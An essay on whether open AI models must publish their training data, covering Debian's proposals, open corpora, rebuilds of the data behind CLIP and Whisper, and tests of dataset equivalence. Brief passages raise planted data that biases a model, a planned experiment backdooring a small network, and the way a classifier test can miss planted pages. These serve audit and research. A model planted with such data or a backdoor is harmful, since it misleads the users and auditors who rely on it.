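If equality is the only test, a developer could pass by deleting its data. Pabs considered it debatable whether software is free when its author deliberately throws away the better form. One contributor to the Debian thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* wanted a standard that didn't depend on what the author had kept. The contributor argued that source code should also let people audit the software and see how its makers built it. The contributor was particularly worried about planted data, such as text that biases a model towards a company's products. Such text would be hard to find in a huge corpus, but even harder to detect through its effects on the parameters alone.

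The audit argument is better than the equality argument for rebuilding a corpus. If the corpus has been deleted, the author and the recipient have equal access, but neither can search it.

### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian is a free operating system maintained by volunteers. The Initiative based its original definition of open source largely on the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which software must meet to enter "main", the section of the archive that counts as Debian proper. In April 2025 Zhou asked the project's developers to vote on AI models. His proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), was that a freely licensed model without its original training data or program would not comply with the guidelines. Eight developers seconded it. The proposal left open whether such models could go into "non-free", a section for material that Debian may distribute but doesn't consider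 free.

Zhou had earlier called models with free licences and secret data "toxic candy". His longer rationale, published by Debian, compares training to compiling. A compiler turns the source files of the text editor Emacs into a program, and people who want to change the program edit those files. Training software likewise turns data into a model, so Zhou counts the data and the training software together as the source. He also denies that anyone can reproduce a model by using the developer's description to collect alternative data, and writes that the result is "a mimic of the original work". This objection applies directly to the Initiative's hospital example.

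The proposal would have affected small programs as well as chatbots. GNU Backgammon, for example, uses a neural network to play. According to another message in the thread, Zacchiroli had looked into it and found a training program under a free licence and training data with no declared licence. The data was probably not subject to copyright, but the case shows that even a board game could need some legal research.

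Other developers drafted alternatives, including Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* (2025), which would accept a model as its own preferred form for modification if its makers really did modify it by further training. Hartman disagreed that people with the original data would choose to start from it, given the cost. But under his draft, a model could not qualify if its makers kept a more preferred form to themselves. A company that retrains from a private corpus might therefore fail Hartman's test too, which makes his proposal closer to the equal-access argument than it first appears.

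Thorsten Glaser's draft, *Counter-Proposal*, was stricter than Zhou's. For a model to enter Debian's main archive, all the works used to train it had to be available, auditable and freely licensed. Debian would also have to train the model while building the package, or someone else would have to be able to repeat the training and get effectively the same model, though not necessarily the same bytes. Another contributor suggested that Debian simply endorse the Open Source AI Definition. A message in the *Proposal Alternative* thread quotes that contributor as saying that a skilled person should be able to "reproduce the data and then the model". Version 1.0 of the definition requires only that such a person be able to reproduce the model approximately.

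Nearly everyone worried about the practicalities of hosting the data. Debian normally keeps source code on its own servers, and volunteers around the world mirror its archive. Gerardo (2025), in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?*, reasoned that if data is part of the source, Debian has to host it, and suggested a special section of the archive that mirrors could skip. Mahinovs (2025), in the later thread on Zhou's proposal, preferred to store the data in an outside archive and have the package point to it. He also argued that recreating a language model requires its original data but modifying it doesn't, and that someone stranded on a desert island would be better off with a model than without one.

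One contributor asked what Debian would gain by mirroring a 100-tebibyte Common Crawl snapshot when a link would do. The file named in the message, `warc.paths.gz`, is a short list of where the snapshot's pieces are stored, so the example was itself a manifest. Zacchiroli agreed that the location matters less than whether the full dataset exists somewhere, but asked what Debian would do with the package if the data disappeared. This could happen even to archived data, because archives can fail or have to delete things.

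Zacchiroli had doubts about the proposal, even though he wanted data in the Initiative's definition. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), he predicted that if it passed, maintainers would have to alter programs to download models on first use, giving users the same models with worse security and less convenience. In another message, he called secret data "less nasty" than secret code, because programmers with enough time can rewrite a closed program and release it freely, but no amount of effort can recreate some datasets under a free licence. This is an argument for tolerating models trained on such data, but it also implies that a description of the data isn't always enough for a rebuild.

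Zhou withdrew his proposal in early May. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) wrote that the community was "underprepared" and that its members had had too little time to write alternatives. He told a colleague that he was not giving up. He planned to scan the archive for packages that the rule would affect, and to plant a backdoor in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to see how people would fix it by editing only its weights. Hartman's option lacked enough seconds. Hartman (2025) formally dropped it on 8 May, in *Withdrawing my option*, to make an accidental vote less likely.

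The question was still open that November, when SFSCON's *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (2025) advertised a talk on how Debian was rethinking its guidelines. In August 2026, Debian voted on the use of AI to help write contributions, the subject of all eight proposals in its *General Resolution* (2026). The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits such tools and leaves the existing rules on licensing and software freedom in force. It doesn't decide whether a model without its training data meets those rules.

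### A data requirement in force

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open software, data and AI systems that serve the United Nations' development goals, has gone further than Debian. An expert group it convened with UNICEF recommended making as much data available as possible, but the Alliance proposed a stricter rule that would continue to require open training data. Nordhaug (2024) explained the proposal in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, the day after the Definition came out. She worried that a looser rule for AI would undermine the Alliance's own standards for open data.

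The Alliance finalised the decision in February 2025, according to *A Different Take on AI* (2025), and began accepting AI systems in May. Applicants must provide the datasets they used to train, validate and test the system, under licences that meet the Open Definition, a standard for open content. Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, states the rule without exceptions and admits that it may exclude some systems. For example, a hospital that kept its scans private would not qualify, even if it described them perfectly.

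A report for the Asian Development Bank recommended treating openness as a matter of degree and allowing controlled access to sensitive data. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied in June that openness remains a pass-or-fail threshold for the Alliance, and that its current framework doesn't cover gated or closed data. They acknowledged that some useful systems fail for this reason and said the Alliance was reviewing the clause, so it may change.

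### What developers have released

The Allen Institute has published the pre-training data for each generation of its OLMo models. It released the 3-trillion-token Dolma along with the tools used to build it. In 2024, it published a 3.9-trillion-token mix for OLMo 2, most of it from DCLM, a web corpus that another group had already released. In late 2025, it released Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, with a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and a training mix of about 5.9 trillion.

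Anyone can download these corpora, but not every document in them is freely licensed. Dolma and FineWeb both have an open licence called ODC-By, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that this licence covers only the collection, and each document's author keeps the copyright. Dolma would therefore satisfy someone who wants to inspect or retrain on the actual data, but not the Free Software Foundation or Glaser. One participant in the Initiative's thread *Training data access* wanted to settle for this kind of "open access", because requiring fully open licences would exclude perhaps 99% of existing models.

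Kandpal and colleagues, a team that includes EleutherAI and the Allen Institute, tried to meet the stricter standard. Their Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and program code. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. A notice may cover only one picture on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where everything had an open licence. They also transcribed over 1.1 million YouTube videos. They left out sources with licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

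Common Corpus, a similar collection, is almost as large at 7.4 terabytes but contains much less English because it covers more languages. Kandpal and colleagues criticise it for not keeping full licence information for every document and for using one of the sources they had rejected.

The team released the Common Pile in a fairly raw state, along with the filtered version used for training, the code for collecting and processing the data, and two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. It trained one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion so that it could compare them with older models of the same size and training compute.

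The first Comma model beat its rivals, including the original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was especially good at programming and did well on exam-style questions, but was weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The second model was competitive with Llama 2 and an OLMo model, even though the team had repeated the same data, up to 16 times for some sources. Fontana's prediction about toy examples was therefore too pessimistic, at least by the standards of 2023.

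Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests, but their training budgets differ, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap is due to licensing. In a smaller but more informative experiment, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile version beat those trained on Common Corpus and two other openly licensed collections on every benchmark, but the FineWeb version did better on most. EleutherAI attributes this to FineWeb's much larger pool, which lets its makers discard more. That seems plausible, but Kandpal and colleagues also note that the Common Pile has few of the personal blogs, hobby pages and sports articles that help with HellaSwag, a shortage that adding more of its existing kinds of text wouldn't fix.

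### What a release adds and what is still missing

The Common Pile is a good argument for releasing data, because its makers built much of it from other people's corpora. They took peS2o, a published collection of scientific papers, and The Stack v2, a collection of program code, and kept only the openly licensed material. They cleaned most of their text with the Dolma tools. With only a description of peS2o, they would have known which kinds of papers it contained, but they would have had to collect and convert the papers again before filtering them.

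The Common Pile's developers could also test one source's effect on their own model. The source contained material written as tasks, which might have given the model an unfair advantage on the benchmarks. They removed it, trained again and found little difference except on HellaSwag. Anyone with the published data and enough computing power can repeat this check or try it with another source. Someone with only a recipe can run a similar experiment on a similar corpus, but a different result might come from differences between the two corpora rather than from removing the source.

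A release doesn't prove that the model trained on exactly those files. Outsiders have to trust the institute's account of how closely the reconstructed Olmo 3 mixes match the training data. A dishonest developer could publish a fake dataset as easily as describe one, although sceptics can search a published dataset and train on it. A finished corpus also omits the pages that the filters removed. A researcher who suspects that a quality classifier discarded too much dialect writing therefore needs the raw pool as well, and the Common Pile helps by coming in both raw and filtered versions.

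The obligation to supply data can also burden people who only pass a model on. A participant in *Training data access* argued that everyone who included an open model in a program would have to make sure its dataset stayed available, even if someone took the original copy down. Debian's developers had the same worry about links.

Retraining costs too much for most recipients. One programmer in the LWN discussion, danielthompson, said he could not store a large training set or pay to train on it, so open data currently gave him little beyond what an open model did. He still wanted the data released because he expected to have more storage and computing power later.

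## The view that a working substitute is enough

Researchers who need a corpus that its developer won't release often build a replacement. Few of them have joined the argument over definitions, but their work implies a looser standard than either side's. By that standard, a dataset is reproduced if models trained on the new version perform about as well as models trained on the original, even if the documents differ. The Open Source Initiative also judges equivalence by the finished system, but it expects the original developer to explain how to build an equivalent one. Researchers who build substitutes require nothing from the developer, and sometimes have only a paragraph in a paper to work from.

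A substitute corpus is enough for most experiments on how models learn, and for a company that wants to sell a rival model. It also makes researchers and companies less dependent on the original developer, who might change the licence or stop offering the model. People who only want to evaluate or compare models can manage with published parameters, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026).

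But auditing what a particular model saw requires that model's own training data, not a substitute. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a training run in which anyone can verify every operation on every sample.

OpenWebText was an early substitute for WebText, the unreleased corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. WebText contained the text of about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Later in 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University collected Reddit links by the same rule and published OpenWebText, which was about the same size. Reddit users had done most of the selecting, so Gokaslan and Cohen could repeat the main step without knowing much else about OpenAI's pipeline. Most later rebuilds, including the 2023 attempt to reproduce the LLaMA training data, required more guesswork.

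### What OpenAI disclosed about CLIP

The best-documented case involves images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photo, a user gives CLIP a caption for each possible answer and picks the one most similar to the photo. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP has not trained on the test's labelled examples. The usual test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

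OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from unnamed public sources on the internet. It searched for pairs whose captions contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, plus word pairs that often appear together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

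OpenAI released the trained CLIP models but neither the pairs nor the list. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the data is still unavailable, and most people who replicate CLIP use datasets from a group called LAION instead.

### How LAION and Meta chose their pairs

LAION is a nonprofit that began as a volunteer effort to build open datasets. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe how they built its first large collection. They went through Common Crawl's metadata files and extracted every image that had alt text, the short description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. They downloaded the images, discarded those smaller than 5 kilobytes or with fewer than five characters of text, and removed duplicates. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each remaining image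 and its text, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs were left. LAION published the images' addresses and captions but not the images, so the collection shrinks as images go offline.

Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they had "closed the gap" to the private datasets behind models such as CLIP, but their evidence was slight. They trained an image generator on about 7 million of their image-caption pairs, used CLIP to pick the best 8 of 128 generated pictures for each caption, and found the results good enough.

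In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu, Xie and colleagues at Meta tried to recover OpenAI's actual method. They started by rebuilding the list of 500,000 queries. OpenAI had not disclosed its cut-offs for word pairs or article titles, so the team set the word-pair cut-off to admit about 100,000 pairs and filled the rest of the list with titles. They couldn't find the search volumes OpenAI had used to measure popularity, so they substituted page views from 26 random days between April 2018 and September 2022, a period that runs well past CLIP's release in early 2021.

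The team also had to guess the source. It chose Common Crawl and found 1.6 billion pairs whose caption contained at least one entry from the list. About 114,000 entries had no matches, while the 16,000 most common entries accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The entry "photo" alone matched 54 million times.

To even this out, the team applied OpenAI's limit of 20,000 as a probability. If $n_e$ is the number of matches for entry *e*, that entry selects each of its captions with probability $\min(1, 20000/n_e)$, and a pair stays if at least one of its entries selects it:

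$$P(\text{keep}) = 1-\prod_e\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{20000}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

A caption that matches only "photo" has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept, but it is always kept if it also names a beetle with fewer than 20,000 matches. This sampling left 400 million image-caption pairs, and it requires neither the images nor an image model.

### How the models compare

Xu and colleagues tested the same three model designs on each dataset. The table lists the models in order of increasing compute and gives their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the average over 26 tests in brackets.

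| Model design | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | Meta's rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 (56.6) | 62.9 (57.6) | 65.5 (58.2) |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 (59.6) | 67.0 (60.4) | 70.8 (61.1) |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 (65.7) | 72.7 (64.5) | 76.2 (67.1) |

By these numbers, both rebuilds are working substitutes, and Meta's is better than the original. But some of the smaller gaps may come from differences in training. The LAION figures are for models published by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models of this type. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues report only 60.0% for LAION's data with the smallest design.

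LAION's shortfall on ImageNet grows from half a point to nearly three as the models get larger. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) fitted curves of the form $E=\beta C^{\alpha}$, where *E* is the error rate and *C* is the computing used for training. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for those trained on LAION data, so ten times the computing would cut the error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for LAION's. LAION's models improved faster at finding the right image for a caption. The OpenAI curve rests on only three models, so the exact exponents are uncertain, but it would be unwise to assume that a substitute's results on a small model hold for a large one.

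More data nearly closed the gap on ImageNet. A ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, a later collection of 2.3 billion image-text pairs, scored 75.2% against CLIP's 75.5%. But on COCO, a set of captioned photos, it put the right image among its top five 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for CLIP. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused these differences, since the models had the same design and changing the batch size (how many pairs the model processes at once) had little effect.

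Meta's higher scores are useful to anyone who wants a good model, but they are weak evidence that the team recovered OpenAI's method, because a faithful copy should score about the same. Common Crawl may have been a better source than OpenAI's, or one of the team's guesses may have happened to improve the results. The limit on common entries clearly mattered, since ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.9% when the team trained on all 1.6 billion matching pairs without it. Limits of 15,000 or 35,000 worked nearly as well as 20,000, so a developer could have helped a lot by disclosing only that it limited common entries, even without giving the exact number.

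### LAION needed the original model

LAION filtered its dataset with CLIP, which it could not have done if OpenAI had kept the model private. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the dataset as an imitation of OpenAI's data that still relies on OpenAI's model as a filter. Xu and colleagues go further and call the filtering a form of distillation, in which information about OpenAI's image-text pairs passes through CLIP into LAION's dataset.

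This weakens the claim to independence. Suppose CLIP's training data included few pictures of some regional costume, and CLIP matched such pictures badly with their correct names. LAION's filter would then tend to drop those pairs, and a model trained on the remaining pairs could inherit the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often this happens. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on LAION's largest collection, acknowledges that the filter introduces a bias that is hard to assess while CLIP's training data is closed.

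Meta's rebuild avoids the problem because it selects captions by matching text. However, the team used Meta's internal systems to identify English text and remove offensive images. An outsider can run the published selection code but would have to replace those two filters.

The starting pool matters too. When the team applied its method to DataComp's unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs, it got slightly lower average scores than with its own pool, even though the team selected a billion pairs instead of 400 million. It suspects the cause is DataComp's collection method, which took only full web addresses and skipped the abbreviated ones that many sites use for their own images.

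### Equal averages and different abilities

OpenAI itself had tested how much the choice of data mattered. Radford and colleagues took YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr photos, and kept the roughly 15 million with an English title or description. They trained one model on these photos and another of the same design on an equally large sample of OpenAI's data. Across all the zero-shot tests, the Flickr model averaged 29.6% and the model trained on OpenAI's data averaged 30.0%.

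This result strongly supports the substitute view, at least at this small scale. The two collections came from different places, and OpenAI had put much more work into one of them, yet the averages were almost equal. Radford and colleagues concluded that their approach could use "any reasonably filtered collection" of captioned images, and suspected that the main advantage of their own collection was its size.

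The two models' scores differed considerably on individual tests. The Flickr model identified 48.6% of flowers, against 21.7% for the model trained on OpenAI's sample, and 19.9% of birds against 4.5%. It was worse at recognising cars, with 3.8% against 10.9%. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each model, the gap on cars widened to 19 points. They speculate that people on Flickr photograph a lot of birds and flowers. The true differences could be larger because OpenAI's data included the Flickr photos, though these made up only about 4% of it.

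Despite the nearly equal averages, anyone making a bird-identification app would find one of these datasets a poor substitute for the other.

The full-size rebuilds showed the same pattern. With the largest of the three designs, Meta's model averaged only 1.4 points above CLIP, but it was 12.6 points better at identifying bird species and 14.7 points worse at reading handwritten digits. *CompoSET* (2026), a study of whether models notice small changes to a picture or caption, compares ViT-B/16 models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-400M. Both score 78.5% on the SugarCrepe test, but on ColorBench, where guessing gives 50%, CLIP scores 48.8% and the LAION model scores 56.2%.

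Models with similar scores can also differ in social bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether each model placed words and images for different races, sexes and ages closer to pleasant or unpleasant concepts. The choice of dataset predicted the results better than any other choice developers made in building the model, and architecture hardly mattered. Datasets filtered with more sophisticated methods to raise test scores tended to go with more bias. These are correlations, but they suggest that a rebuilder who picks the best-scoring dataset could end up with a more biased model.

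An experiment on language models tests more directly whether substitute data can perform well without resembling the original. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an outsider has a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. The researchers' program searches public text for documents that would push the first set of parameters towards the second. In one test, they fine-tuned a Llama model on web documents and had the program choose 1,000 substitutes from Wikipedia. Training on the real documents gave a perplexity of 2.01, compared with 2.30 for the chosen substitutes and 3.31 for random passages. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

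The chosen passages were therefore much better substitutes than the random ones, but they were barely closer to the real documents on the researchers' measure of distance between datasets (1.329, compared with 1.331 for the random passages). The researchers tested the method only on fine-tuning data, and it needs the original model, as LAION's filter does.

### Rebuilds since 2025

The closest recent parallel to CLIP is Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released without its training data. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) gathered 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts from the public internet and filtered them down to 1 million. Many online transcripts come from speech recognition programs, often bad ones. Removing transcripts with signs of this, such as repeated lines, cut a small test model's word error rate from 37.2% to 22.7%.

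The team kept Whisper's design but had to write its own training code, because OpenAI hadn't published any. Its medium-sized model got 12.8% of words wrong on average across 14 sets of short recordings, against 12.4% for Whisper. The largest model was further behind, with 13.0% against 12.2% for the original large Whisper. Retraining it on 680,000 hours of audio, the amount OpenAI had used, reduced its error rate to 12.6%.

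Results on individual tests differed less than they did for CLIP. The medium model was about two points better than Whisper on one set of telephone calls and three points worse on recordings of dinner parties. One likely reason for the smaller differences is that any large collection of English speech covers most of the same words, whereas a collection of photos can easily contain very few birds.

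For vision, *OpenVision* (2025) reports that its models, trained only on public data, match or beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP as the image-reading part of a chatbot. The models also use a different training method, so their performance can't be credited to the data alone. *OpenVision 2* (2025) explains that the data is DataComp's set of a billion image-text pairs, with new captions from a model built on Meta's Llama 3. DataComp's developers had used CLIP as a filter, so the substitute depends on released weights from both OpenAI and Meta.

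Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from open datasets, for about $6,900 in computing. On average across 15 benchmarks, it beats Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and approaches Qwen2.5-1.5B, two small models from 2024 whose training data Alibaba has not released. The team didn't try to imitate that data, and its model is somewhat larger and uses newer training methods. The result is therefore good evidence that a small laboratory can compete without Alibaba's corpus, but weaker evidence that the team's corpus is equivalent to it. Luo and colleagues also warn that benchmark questions may have leaked into the data used later in training, which could have raised some scores.

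Luo and colleagues also relied on somebody else's model. To decide which data to use, they trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, another Alibaba model, on samples from the candidate datasets and compared the benchmark scores. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) raises the harder question of whether a model would count as fully open if it were trained on a public dataset generated by a proprietary model. Even with all the prompts and code, outsiders could repeat the generation process only while the proprietary model's owner kept selling access. Luo and colleagues' comparison is easier to repeat because anyone can download Qwen3-0.6B, although only Alibaba knows exactly what that model was trained on.

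## How to test whether two datasets are equivalent

Someone who has rebuilt a corpus can compare it with the original by counting the documents the two share, by checking whether a classifier can tell their texts apart, or by training a model on each and comparing the models. A rebuild can pass one of these tests and fail another. The three views of what a developer must release imply different tests. The first two tests require the original corpus, so if the developer keeps it private, only the developer or someone it trusts can run them.

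### Counting shared documents

Recall is the share of the original's documents that also appear in the rebuild. Precision is the share of the rebuild's documents that also appear in the original. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared documents divided by the number of different documents in the two collections together. If *O* is the original and *R* the rebuild:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|O\cap R|}{|O|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|O\cap R|}{|R|}\qquad J=\frac{|O\cap R|}{|O\cup R|}$$

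Suppose an original corpus has 1,000 documents, a rebuild has 900, and they share 750. Recall is 75% and precision is 83%. Together they contain 1,000 + 900 − 750 = 1,150 different documents, so Jaccard similarity is 65%. A rebuild of only 650 documents, all of them from the original, would also have a Jaccard similarity of 65%, so it's better to report recall and precision as well.

Low recall and low precision cause different mistakes in an audit. A researcher who searches the rebuild for a leaked benchmark will not find it if it was in one of the 250 missing documents. The researcher may also find a leaked benchmark in one of the 150 extra documents, which the original model was not trained on.

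The result of comparing two datasets depends on what counts as the same document. If the rebuilder matches documents by web address, a 2019 capture of Wikipedia's Saturn article matches a 2024 capture, however much editors have changed it. With hashes of the extracted text, a single leftover menu entry prevents two otherwise identical copies from matching. MinHash, which estimates how similar two texts are, is a reasonable compromise, but the rebuilder has to choose how similar they must be to count as a match.

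Counting documents also ignores their length. If the 750 shared documents average 400 tokens and the 250 missing ones average 2,000, the rebuild has 75% of the original's documents but only 37.5% of its tokens. Repeated documents cause a similar problem. A page that appears 96 times in FineWeb and once in a rebuild counts as a match, although a model using FineWeb would be trained on that page far more often.

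Overlap can be low even if the rebuilder made no mistake. If two people each take a random 10% of the same pool of pages, they will share only about 10% of their documents, and the Jaccard similarity will be about 5%. *CCNet* (2019), which describes an early pipeline for Common Crawl data, reports little overlap in content between monthly snapshots. A team that ran the right code on the wrong month would therefore probably get a very low overlap. That score is useful if the team wants to find particular documents, but it is weak evidence of whether the two corpora have a similar make-up.

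### The classifier test

To compare the composition of two corpora, a tester can take an equal number of texts from each, label them by source, train a classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. If the corpora have the same composition, the classifier's accuracy will be close to chance, which is about 50% for two corpora or 33.3% for three. Higher accuracy means the corpora differ systematically.

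Torralba and Efros introduced this test for image collections in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". Liu and He repeated it with much larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). Their classifier correctly identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time when choosing among the web collections DataComp, YFCC (from Flickr) and Conceptual 12M. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

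Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tried the same test on text. They used seven corpora made from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, the web pages in Dolma, and RedPajama-V2. For each comparison, they trained a language model with 160 million parameters as a classifier, using 160 million tokens from each corpus, and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each.

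The classifier was 74.8% accurate at telling apart C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, although their makers used similar filters and deduplication methods. In pairwise tests, it distinguished DCLM from each of the other corpora with at least 97% accuracy. The hardest pair was C4 and Dolma's web pages, at 69.4%.

People are much worse than the classifier at telling datasets apart. Mansour and Heckel gave two machine learning researchers examples from C4 and FineWeb, then asked them to sort 50 new texts from each. The researchers got 63% right on average, while the classifier got about 88%. Two people are too few for a precise estimate of human ability, but a rebuilder shouldn't judge two corpora equivalent because a few pages from each look alike.

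### What the classifier picks up

Mansour and Heckel call these statistical traces of a pipeline "fingerprints". To find out what the fingerprints consist of, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite texts from C4 and FineWeb, then trained new classifiers on the rewrites. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.2% when the model rewrote each text sentence by sentence and kept its format. It fell to 79.5% with freer rewriting, and to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged line breaks, lists and other formatting.

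They also removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces without changing the words, and accuracy was 72.4%. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies got 63.5%. Layout therefore accounts for a good part of the difference between C4 and FineWeb, but vocabulary and subject matter differ too. GPT-4o mini sorted samples from all seven corpora by topic and found much less advertising in the four filtered with machine learning than in C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

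Layout can distort classifier accuracy as a measure of how different two corpora are. DCLM is easy to recognise partly because its text extractor often puts blank lines between sentences. Two teams could start with the same pages, use different extractors, and end up with corpora that a classifier can separate almost perfectly. It would make sense to run the test twice, with and without the formatting.

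A result near chance can also be misleading. When Mansour and Heckel froze most of their classifier and trained only its last layer, its accuracy in telling C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb apart was 33.2%, no better than guessing. A tester who relied on that result could have wrongly concluded that the three corpora were equivalent. A much larger classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 82%, compared with 73% for the usual classifier with the same amount of data. Joining several texts from the same corpus into longer passages raised the usual classifier's accuracy to 95.2%. Any standard that relied on this test would have to specify the classifier, the amount of training data and the length of the texts.

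A more basic limitation, which Mansour and Heckel point out, is that the test works badly when two corpora have the same sources in different proportions. Suppose an original is 70% web pages and 30% program code, and a rebuild is 60% web pages and 40% code. If the pages and the code are otherwise alike, the best a classifier can do is label every web page "original" and every piece of code "rebuild". It will be right for 70% of the original's texts and 40% of the rebuild's, or 55% overall. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, even though the rebuild's share of code is a third larger. The test would also miss a few planted pages, because they would hardly affect the average accuracy.

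### Fingerprints in trained models

A classifier can detect differences that hardly matter for training. To test whether these differences mattered, Mansour and Heckel trained a separate small language model on 3.2 billion tokens from each corpus, and another on an equal mixture of all seven. They then measured each model's perplexity on new text from every corpus. The table gives the results for four of the corpora and the mixture, where lower numbers are better.

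| Tested on | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on RefinedWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 33.4 |

The model trained on each corpus predicted that corpus best, but its lead over the other models varied a lot. A model trained on RefinedWeb predicted FineWeb's text almost as well as one trained on FineWeb (perplexity of 35.2 against 34.4), even though a classifier could tell the two corpora apart 75.5% of the time. FineWeb was a poorer substitute for RefinedWeb (38.9 against 35.1), so the direction of substitution matters. None of the other corpora came close to replacing DCLM. DCLM's unusual line breaks may explain part of that gap, since a model that has rarely seen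 them would predict them badly.

The fingerprints also appear in text generated by models trained on the corpora. Mansour and Heckel took three published models, each trained on a single corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate 8,192 texts from a one-token prompt. Their classifier, trained only on the three corpora, matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right corpus, compared with 89.8% of real documents. Further training the models to follow instructions weakened the fingerprints but did not remove them.

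Outsiders can learn something about a private corpus from a model's output. Mansour and Heckel used output from two models with known training mixtures to test a method for estimating those mixtures. The method gave roughly the right proportions for most sources, though it mistook some other Common Crawl text for C4.

To test a rebuilt corpus against the original model, the rebuilder would have to train a second model on the rebuilt corpus and compare the two models' output. Comparing the corpus directly with the original model's output wouldn't work. Classifiers could tell a model's output from its own training data about 90% of the time, so even a perfect rebuild would fail. Comparing the two models' output is also difficult, because models add traces of their own. A classifier trained on output from the three published models could tell the models apart more easily than the corpora behind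 them.

### The missing control

These experiments show that different pipelines leave detectable differences in the data, but not what would happen if two teams followed the same pipeline. The seven corpora differ in their filters and snapshots. C4 comes from April 2019, for example, while Dolma's web pages come from crawls between 2020 and 2023. Without a comparison between two faithful runs of one pipeline, it's hard to say whether a classifier accuracy of 60% would be a good or bad result for a rebuild.

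In the closest control, Liu and He drew several random samples from one image collection and trained a network to tell them apart as if they were separate datasets. The network could do this only by memorising individual images, and adding more images made the task harder. Random sampling alone therefore leaves no pattern that a classifier can use on new images. However, people rebuilding a corpus rarely have the finished original to sample from, and usually have to start with other captures of the web.

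Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) come closer to a rebuilder's situation in *TiC-LM*. They applied one pipeline to 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, using DCLM's rules without its final quality classifier and removing duplicates only within each month. They then trained models on the first month and updated them one month at a time. Models that received only new pages became significantly worse at predicting pages from earlier years, while mixing in older pages reduced this decline.

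Snapshots can therefore differ enough to affect a model even when the recipe stays the same, at least over several years. This evidence comes from perplexity, so it doesn't measure how well a classifier could separate two neighbouring months. The monthly datasets would be good for testing this. A full control would also include running the pipeline twice on a single snapshot, because the same code doesn't always produce the same output.

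### Score gaps and random seeds

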